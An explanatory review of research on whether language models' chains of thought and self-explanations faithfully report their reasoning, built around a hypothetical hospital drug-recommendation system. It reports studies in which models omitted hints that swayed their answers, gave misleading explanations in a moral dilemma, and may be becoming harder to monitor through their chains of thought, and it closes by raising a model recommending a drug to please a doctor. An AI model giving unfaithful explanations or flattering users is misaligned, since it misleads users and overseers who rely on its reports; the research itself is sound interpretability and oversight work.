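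### The dispute over unmentioned hints

In the position paper *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, first circulated in 2025, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that chains of thought can mislead and are neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. They would still use chains of thought for communication and monitoring, but want anyone who offers one as an explanation to test its faithfulness and report the result.

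Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that claims of widespread unfaithfulness rest mostly on tests with planted hints, and that these tests wrongly classify incomplete explanations as unfaithful. Like Sarkar, they treat an explanation as a lossy compression of the computation, so omitting a hint doesn't prove that the explanation misreports the reasoning.

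Zaman and Srivastava first reproduced the finding that chains of thought often leave out a hint that changed the answer. They gave three small open models questions that need several steps of reasoning, together with one of three hints: a Stanford professor's opinion, an answer in the metadata, or black squares beside the suggested option. Among the cases where the hint changed the answer, at least 80 per cent of the chains did not mention it, whichever model, question set and hint they used. They then ran alteration tests on those chains. With one of the models, Llama-3.2-3B, replacing the chain with dots changed the answer in up to 60 per cent of cases. Making that model forget a single step changed the answer in at least half of the cases where they could apply the method. The other models' results were more mixed.

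Their most direct evidence separates two routes by which a hint can act. It can push the model towards an answer directly, or it can change what the model writes, and the changed text can then lead to the answer. In the hospital example, the developer would generate one chain of thought without the note from the head of pharmacy and another with it, choosing a case where the second chain doesn't mention the note. The developer would then mix the records and chains and read off the probability of drug B:

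indirect effect = p(B | record without note, chain written with note) − p(B | record without note, chain written without note)

direct effect = p(B | record with note, chain written without note) − p(B | record without note, chain written without note)

Suppose the probability of B is 0.2 with neither the note nor the chain of reasoning it influenced, 0.6 with only that chain, and 0.3 with only the note. The indirect effect would be 0.4 and the direct effect 0.1, so most of the note's influence would have passed through reasoning that never mentions it.

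When the hint was the professor's opinion, Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect reliably different from zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. The direct effect was generally larger for the metadata hint, which gives the answer away, and the indirect effect was generally larger for the black squares, which are subtler. Two larger models also showed indirect effects in several settings. But for one of them, Qwen-3-32B, the chains of thought written under the metadata hint made the hinted answer less likely.

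Another of their arguments is weaker. They reason that if models omit hints only because a single chain has limited room, generating more chains should eventually produce one that mentions the hint. They measured the chance that at least one of k chains mentions it, which is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where n is the number of chains that led to the hinted answer, c is the number of those that mention the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k chains from n. When the hint was the professor's opinion, this chance came close to 90 per cent at k = 16 for gemma-3-4b but stayed below 50 per cent for the other two small models.

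But this number rises with k whenever any chain mentions the hint. If 10 chains out of 100 mention it, the chance of finding at least one mention is 10 per cent with one chain and about 84 per cent with sixteen. The other 90 chains are no more faithful than before, and the doctor normally reads only one explanation. Zaman and Srivastava acknowledge that the measure can't show why an individual chain omits a hint. They rely on the contrast between hints, since the curve rose steeply for the professor's opinion and stayed nearly flat for the metadata and the black squares in the small models. But the curve would also be flat if models hardly ever mentioned those hints, whatever the reason. In Anthropic's experiment, the chains that omitted the hint were the longer ones, which is hard to explain by a lack of room.

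Their count of mentions was also unreliable. They used a language model to do the counting, and when they compared its results with their own reading, only 36 per cent of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31 per cent of the real ones. Some of the chains counted as not mentioning the hint may therefore have mentioned it. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the alteration tests on chains that contained none of the hint's words and reached the same conclusions.

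They have shown that an explanation can omit a hint and still describe reasoning that helped to produce the answer. Whether that explanation is faithful depends on the question it is supposed to answer. Suppose the note from the head of pharmacy leads the model to focus on the kidneys, and that reasoning leads it to drug B. The kidneys belong in an account of how the model reached B. But the doctor asked why it recommended B rather than A, and without the note it would have recommended A for the same patient. The explanation therefore leaves out what made the difference. Leaving out a minor influence would matter much less.

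Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all chains of thought are faithful. They recommend combining the hint test with alteration tests and the separation of direct and indirect effects, which is compatible with most of what Barez and colleagues ask for. The two groups mainly disagree about how much existing hint experiments prove. Zaman and Srivastava's reply is persuasive about omissions, but less so about the model's invented argument for fish, where the problem is what the model wrote.

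### Predicting the model's other answers

Mayne and colleagues start from the idea that a faithful explanation should help people predict what the model will do in similar cases. If the model recommended drug B because the patient had weak kidneys, someone who knows this should be better at predicting what it will recommend for a similar patient with healthy kidneys. A test based on this idea needs no planted hint, and it works for explanations written after the answer.

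The study used yes-or-no questions drawn from seven public datasets. Three datasets covered heart disease, diabetes and the recurrence of breast cancer. Three others were used to ask whether an employee would leave, whether a person earned more than $50,000, and how a bank's marketing campaign would turn out. The last consisted of moral dilemmas in which a car must hit one group of people or another. Each test used a pair of cases from the same dataset that differed in at most two features, such as two heart patients who differed only in age and cholesterol. There were 1,000 pairs per dataset.

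The model under test answered the question about the first case and explained its answer. A second model, the predictor, saw both cases and the answer to the first, and predicted how the model under test would answer the second. It did this once without the explanation and once with it. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from five families, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and averaged the accuracy of five predictors. They then calculated the normalized simulatability gain (NSG):

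NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation) / (1 − accuracy without explanation)

If the predictors are right 70 per cent of the time without the explanations and 80 per cent with them, the gain is (0.8 − 0.7)/(1 − 0.7), or 33 per cent, because the explanations removed a third of the errors. A rise from 94 to 96 per cent also removes a third of the errors, so it gets the same score. A score of 100 per cent means perfect prediction, and a negative score means that the explanations made the predictions worse.

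All 18 models had positive scores, from 11.0 to 36.5 per cent. The explanations raised the predictors' plain accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The results were similar when the predictors read chains of thought instead of the explanations written for users. The smallest models did worst, but size and score were not clearly related among the commercial models. Scores varied more by subject, averaging 42.8 per cent across the models for diabetes and only 6.0 per cent for the moral dilemmas.

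Some of the remaining errors come from the model's inconsistency. If it answers yes in 60 runs out of 100 and no in the rest, a predictor can't know which answer a particular run will give, even with a perfect explanation. To estimate how much this mattered, Mayne and colleagues ran two models repeatedly and calculated the best score a predictor could reach with full knowledge of their usual answers. The best possible score was 77.8 per cent for Qwen3-32B and 91.0 for gemma-3-27B, while the measured scores were 35.6 and 34.9. Inconsistency therefore accounts for less than half of the shortfall in both models.

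Explanations can improve predictions on average even when some of them make predictions worse. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five predictors to the wrong prediction. This happened in roughly 5 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the model. The smallest model, Qwen 3 0.6B, had the highest rate at 15.1 per cent, compared with 6.4 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 and 7.7 per cent for GPT-5.2.

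In one such case, Mayne and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a moral dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, and explained that since the numbers were equal it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. The researchers then swapped the sexes. Following the principle still meant going straight on, but GPT-5.2 now chose to swerve. It chose the option that killed the men both times, which suggests that the victims' sex mattered, although its explanation cited only the principle. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similarly misleading explanation of the same dilemma.

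The models Mayne and colleagues tested seem mostly to have had trouble describing how they used ordinary, relevant information, rather than sensitive details such as race, even though training discourages models from showing bias. The researchers examined which changes between the two cases went with highly misleading explanations. When the models predicted incomes, their explanations misled more often if education or occupation differed, but no more often than usual if race, sex or age did. For breast cancer, explanations misled most often if radiation therapy differed, even though the tumour's grade had more influence on the models' answers.

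An explanation could also help a predictor even if it didn't draw on any knowledge of what the model did. An outsider who saw the model recommend drug B might correctly guess that the choice had to do with the kidneys. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations scored 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher, even when the outside models were stronger.

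| Model family | Gain from own explanation | Gain from outside model's explanation | Outside gain as a share of own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 92% |

The gains are from Mayne and colleagues, for the top three models in each family, and the shares are calculated from them. Mayne and colleagues take the difference as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves, which experiments on introspection test more directly. The advantage is consistent but small, since a model that could see only the question and the answer also provided around nine-tenths of the predictive benefit. A score of 35 per cent is therefore mostly not a measure of self-knowledge. The explanations may still be true, because models trained on similar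 texts may well decide such cases in similar ways, and an outsider's guess may then be correct.

An explanation can help people predict a model's outputs and still name the wrong cause. Doctors estimate the kidney filtration rate from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. If a patient's record lists both numbers and the model responds only to creatinine, an explanation that cites the filtration rate will still lead to correct predictions for nearly every real patient. An invented patient with normal creatinine and a low filtration rate would expose the error. Mayne and colleagues use real cases because invented ones may not make medical sense, so a test like theirs would seldom include such a patient.

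Conversely, a predictor can fail even with a faithful explanation because it lacks some of the model's beliefs about the world, which is partly why Mayne and colleagues keep the two cases so similar. They also note that their main results cover only yes-or-no questions, and that an average may not offer enough assurance where safety is critical. A doctor who knows that a model's explanations are usually helpful still doesn't know whether a particular one is among the 6 or 7 per cent that mislead.

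### Informative and faithful

Later in 2026, Pachocki and his co-authors at OpenAI wrote in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that they expect models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they scale, though they base this on indirect measures that they call imperfect.

Anwar and colleagues propose to counter such losses with an extra stage of training, in work that two of them summarised for a wider audience in December. They reward chains of thought for being informative about the output. The measure is mutual information, which here means how much reading the chain reduces one's uncertainty about the output, beyond what the question already reveals. For each question the model generates several chains, each followed by an output. The reward for one chain is

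reward = log p(output | question, own chain) − log [average of p(output | question, chain) over all the chains]

divided by the length of the output. For example, suppose drug B has a probability of 0.9 after one chain and an average of 0.5 over all the chains for this patient. With logarithms to base 2, and ignoring the length, the reward is log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.85 bits. If B had a probability of 0.9 after every chain, the reward would be zero, because reading this particular chain wouldn't help anyone predict the recommendation. The training concentrates on the least informative chains, and it penalises changes in which outputs follow a given chain.

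In one experiment, Anwar and colleagues first trained GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter chains of thought, which lowered the chains' scores for legibility and coverage. The new training recovered 56 per cent of the average loss on a set of science questions, while keeping 80 per cent of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics it recovered only 24 per cent of the loss. When they applied the new training to the original model instead, the share of chains with at least one passage that mattered to the answer rose from 41.9 to 45.5 per cent, a difference well within the margin of error, and the chains grew from about 71 sentences to 115.

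Anwar and colleagues want to improve monitorability, which they describe as weaker than complete faithfulness, since a text can give useful evidence of what a model will do without fully accounting for its computation. A chain of thought can even be informative without being faithful at all. An earlier paper by Anwar and others, *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), warns that in the extreme this kind of training could lead a model simply to repeat its output in its chain of thought. The chain "I will recommend drug B" would predict the recommendation perfectly but give no reason for it. A chain that gives a false reason could predict the recommendation just as well, if the model always writes about weight before recommending B and about age before recommending A, while something else determines both the text and the drug.

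A chain of thought can also be faithful without being informative in this sense. If the model recommends drug B for this patient in every run, the question alone is enough to predict the recommendation. Neither an accurate statement that the low filtration rate was decisive nor a false statement that weight was decisive would improve that prediction.

Mayne and colleagues' test is harder to pass with empty text, because their predictor is already given the first answer and an explanation that merely repeats it adds nothing. To score well, an explanation has to help predict the model's answer in a different case. A correct statement about the filtration rate does so even if the model always gives the same answer for the first patient. They suggest that developers could use the score as a training incentive. The score would still reward an explanation that cites the filtration rate when the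 model responds to creatinine, unless the training cases included patients for whom the two numbers support different answers.

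## What models can report about themselves and what their internals show

In tests by Mayne and colleagues, a model shown only a question and another model's answer could explain that answer almost as usefully as the model that gave it. A model's explanation of its own answer may therefore draw on very little knowledge of what happened inside it, as psychologists have long suspected of people's explanations of themselves.

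### People explaining their own choices

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe a study, presented as a consumer survey, in which they asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons. When the interviewer asked directly whether position might have mattered, virtually everyone denied it. The order of the hospital's drug list might affect a language model's recommendation in the same way.

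Nisbett and Wilson think that people explain a choice by judging which causes would be plausible, not by remembering how they made it. People base these judgments on theories they mostly share with those around them. For example, the weave of a stocking seems a plausible reason for liking it, unlike its place on a table. Someone who explains a choice this way isn't lying, and may well be right, because the plausible cause is often the real one.

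Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this idea by having women read a long file about someone applying to be a counsellor. The researchers varied five facts across the files, including whether the applicant was attractive, had superb academic credentials or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The participants rated the applicant on four qualities and then said how each fact had affected each rating. The researchers worked out each fact's true effect by comparing the ratings of participants whose files included it with the ratings of those whose files didn't. They also asked observers, who hadn't seen a file, to guess how such facts would affect someone's ratings. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean none.

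| Rating | Correlation of participants' reports with true effects | Correlation of participants' reports with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How much they liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The participants were right about what had affected their ratings of intelligence, but so were the observers, whose guesses correlated 0.98 with the true effects. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that a correct report shows awareness of one's own reasons only if it is more accurate than the guess of an observer who has only a general description of the situation. The models that Mayne and colleagues tested narrowly met a similar standard.

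Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge several weaknesses in their studies. Position may have tipped the choice of stockings without being its main cause, so people who cited something else may have been partly right. Some may have denied the effect to avoid looking foolish. The studies also don't rule out that people could give accurate reports under other conditions, for example if they were trained to observe their own thinking and interrupted in the middle of a decision.

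*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article about the stockings, argues that sceptics confuse the process of deciding with its psychological causes. Suppose a woman looks along the table, examines the last pair longest and decides that its weave is fine. "I chose it for the weave" could accurately describe how she decided, even if she examined the weave so closely only because of the pair's position. But her answer doesn't explain why she chose this pair rather than an identical one. The note from the head of pharmacy could affect a model much as the pair's position affected her, by leading it to write about kidneys.

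People do better with some other questions. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, ran five studies in which people chose between options that differed in several ways, as rental homes do, and then said how they had chosen. They used computational models to infer each person's method from the choices, and compared it with what the person said. Accuracy varied a lot but was often high, and higher than a sample of decision scientists had predicted. Participants were also more accurate than informed outside observers, so their reports met the standard that Nisbett and Wilson had set.

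A tenant may therefore know how she weighed rent against distance from work without knowing that the order in which she saw the flats also affected her choice. If language models are like people in this respect, the doctor might get an accurate answer about how the system weighed the patient's kidneys against his age, but a false one about the drug list.

### How attribution graphs work

Researchers can come close to suppressing a single thought in a language model and seeing if its output changes. Nisbett and Wilson couldn't do this with people, though they could vary what people saw. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku using attribution graphs, diagrams of the steps a model took to turn one prompt into one output.

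Most individual units in a network respond to many unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. The researchers therefore train a replacement model, a second network that imitates the first using artificial units called features. It has 30 million features, but only a small number are active on any one prompt. Many respond to one recognisable concept. To label a feature, the researchers look at the texts that activate it. If nearly all of those texts were about kidney failure, they would call it a kidney-failure feature.

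The replacement model only approximates the original, so for each prompt the researchers add error nodes, which make up the difference between the two models' numbers. Nobody can interpret these nodes. The researchers also copy the original model's attention patterns, which control how information moves between tokens, and treat them as fixed.

Once the attention patterns are fixed, the influences on a feature simply add up:

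input to feature t = sum of (aₛ × wₛₜ) over all earlier nodes s, plus a constant

Here aₛ is how active node s is on this prompt, and wₛₜ is the strength of its connection to node t. Each product aₛwₛₜ becomes an arrow from s to t in the graph. For example, a feature for "avoid drug A" might receive 6 units from a feature for weak kidneys, 1 from a feature for old age and 0.1 from a feature for the order of the list.

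The full graph is too large to read, so the researchers prune it by removing nodes and arrows that contribute little to the output. Pruning would probably remove the 0.1. They then manually group features with related meanings.

The graph is a hypothesis about the original model, because it comes from an imitation of that model. To test it, the researchers suppress a group of features in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts. They finalize the labels and groups before seeing the results.

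In one example, Claude answered "Austin" when completing a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". It also showed a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model used a shortcut alongside the two-step route. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento".

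The researchers also tested a medical case. They described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and mildly raised liver enzymes, and asked Claude which one other symptom to ask about. Claude chose visual disturbances. The graph showed features for pregnancy and blood pressure activating features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt had not named. Those features activated features for other symptoms of pre-eclampsia. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, Claude's most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, a common symptom of the gallbladder and bile-duct disorders that it had also represented as possible diagnoses.

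Lindsey and colleagues stress that this was a textbook case and that it does not show people can trust a model's medical answers without an expert.

### Adding 36 and 59

The two paths by which Claude added 36 and 59 come from the same research. The graph shows the steps along each:

- **Rough size.** Features for adding a number near 57 led to a feature for adding a number near 36 to one near 60, which led to a feature for a sum near 92.
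- **Last digit.** A feature for a second number ending in 9 led to a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which led to a feature for a sum ending in 5.

The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95. Neither path carries a 1.

The researchers also built a graph for the answer in the longer conversation, where Claude described the schoolbook method, and found the same features. They checked because the original graph came from a shorter prompt, and Claude might have carried the 1 in the longer conversation.

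The self-explanation is partly right, because the last digit did come from adding 6 and 9. But it leaves out the rough estimate and describes carrying instead. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training texts, but developed its own method of adding during training without following any such description. This is close to Nisbett and Wilson's theory about people, with schoolbook arithmetic as the shared theory of how anyone adds two numbers.

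The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active outside ordinary sums, when the model completed the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 1959 to a *Polymer* volume number gives its year of publication. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, so the label is unlikely to fit by coincidence.

### What an internal account leaves out

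Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried. The examples they published are successful cases, and even these graphs are incomplete.

Error nodes hide some of the computation, and pruning removes some. Because the attention patterns are held fixed, a graph can show what information reached the recommendation from the drug list, but not why the model attended to some parts of the list more than others. If drug B gained its advantage because being listed first drew more of the model's attention, the graph would not explain why. This is a problem for the doctor because a self-explanation is also likely to miss the influence of the list's order.

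Suppression tests have limits too. In a study of why Claude declines to answer questions about people it doesn't recognise, the researchers had to push features far beyond their normal activity to get interesting effects. They took this as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism.

In medicine, the researchers found that the model often used many rules of thumb in parallel, some more clinically sound than others. In one case, Claude suggested asking a tired, breathless man with swollen ankles about chest pain. It wrote that the answer would significantly change the diagnosis. Chest pain is a good way to tell heart failure from acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart. The graph contained features for both conditions, but the researchers could not tell from it whether the model had compared how likely chest pain was in each.

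Lindsey and colleagues call the model's complexity their most consistent finding, and think that only an "overwhelmingly large causal graph" could describe its mechanisms faithfully. This view agrees with Suzuki and Wang's conclusion about complete accounts, though it is based on experience rather than proof. The complexity also means that if researchers searched a model's internals for an effect of the drug list and found none, there would still be a significant chance that they had missed it.

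### Several accounts of one behaviour

Even if researchers could find every step, more than one account might fit, and addition already has two. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three mid-sized language models and found that the models represent numbers as a generalised helix, a shape like a coiled spring. A point's height on the spring can record a number's rough size, and its angle can record a repeating property such as the last digit. They propose that the models add two numbers by manipulating the helices for both to produce the helix for the sum. This may describe the two paths found in Claude in different terms, or these models may add differently from Claude.

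Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied the problem in networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained one to compute XOR, a function of two inputs that gives 1 if exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logical operations, including these two:

- (a or b) and not (a and b)
- (a and not b) or (b and not a)

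Both methods give the right output for all four possible inputs, but through different intermediate steps. Méloux and colleagues wanted to know if the usual tests could show which method the network used.

The network had two hidden layers of three units each. The researchers tested every circuit, meaning every part of the network that connects inputs to output, and found 85 that still computed XOR with the rest of the network removed. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's units as logical operations consistent with their activations, and found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in all.

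They also started from two candidate methods and searched for units that behaved like each method's intermediate steps. When they intervened on both the method and the network, requiring the outputs to match every time, they found 159 perfect matches, including some for each method. Interventions are usually the strongest evidence for an account of a network's internals, but in this network they could not distinguish between the two methods.

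When the researchers increased each hidden layer from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network they trained had exactly one interpretation. Networks that learned several tasks at once had fewer interpretations, at least up to four tasks. In a larger network that classified handwritten digits as zeros or ones, the researchers found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

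These numbers somewhat overstate the disagreement, because the same method in a different set of units counts as a separate explanation. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the networks are also tiny compared with language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because in their experiments this did not narrow the explanations to one.

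A network may therefore pass many tests without those tests identifying one set of intermediate reasons for its outputs. Suppose a small medical network chooses between drugs A and B, and recommends B exactly when the kidneys are weak and the liver is healthy. It might recommend B only if it detects both conditions. Or it might recommend B by default and switch to A if it detects healthy kidneys or a weak liver. Both accounts predict the same drug for every patient with both test results. But if a patient has weak kidneys and no liver result, the first kind of network would recommend A and the second would recommend B.

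Both accounts still give the doctor the same answer about whether the kidney result made the difference for this patient, and the network has only one record of activations. But there may be no single correct way to summarise the steps between input and output, unless someone finds a case on which the summaries disagree. Méloux and colleagues mention a pragmatic view that having several summaries is acceptable as long as an explanation lets people predict or control the system. That may be true for a doctor whose patients all have complete test results, but it isn't for a developer who wants to know what the network will do with incomplete records.

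### Inserting a concept and asking about it

To test whether a model can report on its own activations, researchers need to know something about what is in them. Jack Lindsey arranged this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) by putting a concept there himself. He recorded a model's activations on a prompt about a word such as "bread" and subtracted the average activations for other words. The result is a list of numbers, v, that roughly represents the concept. He then told the model that researchers could insert thoughts into its activations, asked if it noticed one, and changed the activations at one layer:

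new activations = old activations + s × v

where s sets the strength. The text of the prompt was the same whether or not he inserted anything, so the model couldn't find the answer there.

A trial succeeded only if the model first said that it noticed a thought and then named the right concept. The order mattered because inserting the concept "bread" makes a model more likely to write "bread", and a model that had already written the word for no apparent reason could infer from its own text that something was wrong.

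Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models, succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials when the concept was inserted at the best layer and strength. If the insertion was too weak, models didn't detect it, and if it was too strong, the concept took over their text. In 100 trials with nothing inserted, Opus 4.1 never reported a thought. Some other models did report thoughts that weren't there, and models that had been through pre-training only did so often.

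A "yes" from Opus 4.1 is therefore much more informative than a "no". If Lindsey inserted a concept in half of the trials and the model answered "no" in 80 per cent of those, a "no" would lower the probability that a concept was present only from 50 to about 44 per cent. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain, since a model with a true rate of 3 per cent would have about a 5 per cent chance of giving no false alarms in 100 trials.

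The result could have explanations other than introspection. Lindsey tested whether the insertions just made the model more inclined to say yes by asking questions whose correct answer was no, and they did not produce more yeses. It is harder to rule out that the model detects only that something is unusual, and then names the right concept because the insertion pushes it to write that word. Lindsey thinks some kind of anomaly detector may be involved, and warns that models may invent the further details they give about their inner states.

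In another experiment, he inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", as if it were a model's own answer, and then asked the model if it had meant to say that. Models usually replied that it was an accident. But if he had also inserted the concept of bread into their activations before that point, they were more likely to say they had meant it, and sometimes made up a reason. This suggests that the models' reports depended partly on their earlier activations, not only on the text. It also shows that a report can depend on what happened inside a model and still give a false reason for the output.

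Detecting a concept in a model's activations is also easier than determining how it affected the output. If the hospital's system could report that its activations represented "kidneys" when it recommended drug B, the doctor would still not know whether that representation led to the recommendation.

### Training models to describe themselves

Training may improve such reports. Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, ran a version of the human choice studies on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They trained the models to choose between flats, loans or holidays according to random weights that the researchers had picked in advance. An option's score was

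score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where x₁ might be how quiet a flat is, and w₁ how much quietness counts. The training examples contained choices but never the weights. When the researchers then asked the models how much each quality counted, the models' answers matched the weights well.

The researchers next trained the models on correct reports of this kind. The models' reports became more accurate, including about choices the models had not learned from the researchers' examples. A hospital's developer could try the same with kidney function, age and drug interactions.

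The check is strong because the researchers had chosen the weights themselves. It shows that the models' reports were accurate, but not how the models arrived at them. A model might have direct access to how it weighs things, or it might represent a few imaginary choices and infer the weights from those, as a person can work out that she values quiet by recalling the flats she has liked. Either method would help a doctor who wants to know how the system weighs age. But inferring weights from choices would probably miss an influence that the model doesn't represent as a possible reason, such as list order.

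Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to describe what their internal features represent, predict what would happen if researchers altered certain activations, and identify which parts of the input influenced the output. After tens of thousands of examples, the models could answer new questions of these kinds to some degree. A model trained to explain itself generally did so better than a different model trained to explain it, even when the other model was more capable. By Nisbett and Wilson's standard, this is evidence that models have some privileged access to their own internals.

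The answers used in that training came from existing interpretability methods. If a method labelled a feature "kidney failure" when the feature responded to old age, the model would learn to repeat the mistake, and its report would match the method's label because it had been trained on that label.

### Reading words from the activations

In July 2026, Anthropic published a method for finding what a model could put into words at a given moment, whether or not it does. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens. For a given layer, they calculate how a tiny change in the activations would alter the last layer's numbers, for the current token and all later ones. They average this over many positions in 1,000 texts:

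J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

where h stands for the activations at the chosen layer and h_final for those at the last layer. To read the activations on a new prompt, they multiply them by J and apply the model's usual final step, which turns the result into a score for every token. The highest-scoring tokens are the words that these activations tend to make the model write, now or later.

Averaging over many texts picks out activations that make the model ready to use a word in general, rather than ones that might raise the chance of that word for reasons peculiar to a single text.

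When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it wrote the numbers. The lens also showed words such as "halfway" and "done" as the count progressed, along with "thoughts" and "consciousness". In other tests, the lens showed that a model had recognised a bug in some code or identified a protein's function from its sequence.

The name "workspace" comes from a theory in neuroscience that the brain makes a small part of its activity available for speech, planning and deliberate reasoning, while most of its processing happens separately. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, illustrates this by contrasting a plan about where to go shopping with the control of breathing. Gurnee and colleagues argue that language models have a similar division, but take no position on whether models have experiences.

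A list of words read from the activations could be plausible but wrong, as a model's explanation of its own answer can be. The researchers therefore also changed the activations. When they suppressed the workspace representations, the model still wrote fluently and made many automatic inferences, but it had trouble with more complex reasoning that it did not write out.

They also trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved in uninterrupted conversations, where the training had not directly taught it to behave better. After the training, the lens showed words such as "honest" in those conversations, and removing the corresponding representations largely undid the improvement. What the model was ready to say about itself therefore seems to have affected what it did. A self-report that draws on the workspace could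 be about something that affects the output.

But most of the model's features lie outside the workspace. If the rough estimate of 92 is one of them, that would explain why Claude could do the sum but couldn't report how. The influence of a drug list's order could also lie outside the workspace. Asking the system more carefully, or training it to be more honest, would not reveal an influence that it can't put into words.

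The lens's readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. In its basic form, it finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, which excludes many drug names. Gurnee and colleagues have extended it to some longer words and phrases, and they describe the lens as an approximate and incomplete picture of the workspace.

Anthropic also sought outside opinions. Its *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the theory that inspired the work. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they report that they exchanged several rounds of questions with Lindsey during the research, and that Anthropic revised its report partly in response. This scrutiny is useful, but it differs from having another laboratory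 repeat the experiments.

Other methods produce sentences instead of lists of words. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in plain English. A developer could ask one of these models what the hospital's system represented about the patient just before it recommended drug B.

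An oracle is itself a language model, so it might guess a sensible answer without using the activations, much as Nisbett and Wilson's observers did without seeing a file. The researchers therefore tested oracles on models that had been given extra training on information absent from the prompt, such as facts about an invented person. The oracles could recover some of this information, although they had never trained on activations from models altered in this way. In four tests, the best oracles did at least as well as earlier methods that use a model's internals. These tests show that oracles can find information in activations, but not that the information caused a particular output. To establish that, researchers would have to change the activations and rerun the model.

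### When a self-report and an internal account agree

Suppose the hospital's developer builds an attribution graph, and it shows that the patient's weak kidneys led to the recommendation of drug B, as the system told the doctor. If suppressing the kidney features also changes the recommendation to drug A, the developer has good evidence that the kidneys were among the causes. The system's explanation is then faithful in what it states.

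The pre-eclampsia case comes close to this. Claude gave pre-eclampsia in writing as its reason for asking about visual disturbances. The graph showed pre-eclampsia features leading to that answer, and the answer changed when the researchers suppressed those features.

But any obstetrician could have written the same rationale from the prompt alone. The agreement shows that the rationale was right about pre-eclampsia, but not that the model had any special knowledge of its own workings. The doctor might not care about the difference for this patient, but it matters for later ones, because a system that explains itself by citing what medicine would normally recommend will be right only when its real reasons are normal too. Checking an explanation against the internals is most useful when an outsider would not have guessed it.

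Agreement is also weaker evidence if one account influenced the other. Researchers who have read that the kidneys were the reason may look harder for kidney features and label a doubtful feature as one. They can reduce this risk by labelling the features before they read the self-explanation. A similar problem arises if the model has learned to repeat the results of interpretability methods, in which case a test with planted weights would be better evidence.

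The system's report and the developer's graph could agree and still be incomplete. Both could omit the order of the drug list, since the system might be unable to put it into words and the graph treats attention as fixed.

The self-explanation and the graph could also agree on a bad reason. If the system had learned from its training texts that the kidneys clear drug A, when in fact the liver does, both would trace the recommendation to the patient's weak kidneys. The doctor would then have a faithful explanation for what might be the wrong drug.

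## What a faithful account of motive would require

Suppose that when the doctor asked the system about her patient, she mentioned that she had always liked drug B. The system recommended B and cited the patient's weak kidneys. She now suspects it recommended B to please her, which is a claim about its motive. A motive is the goal for which someone, or perhaps something, acts.

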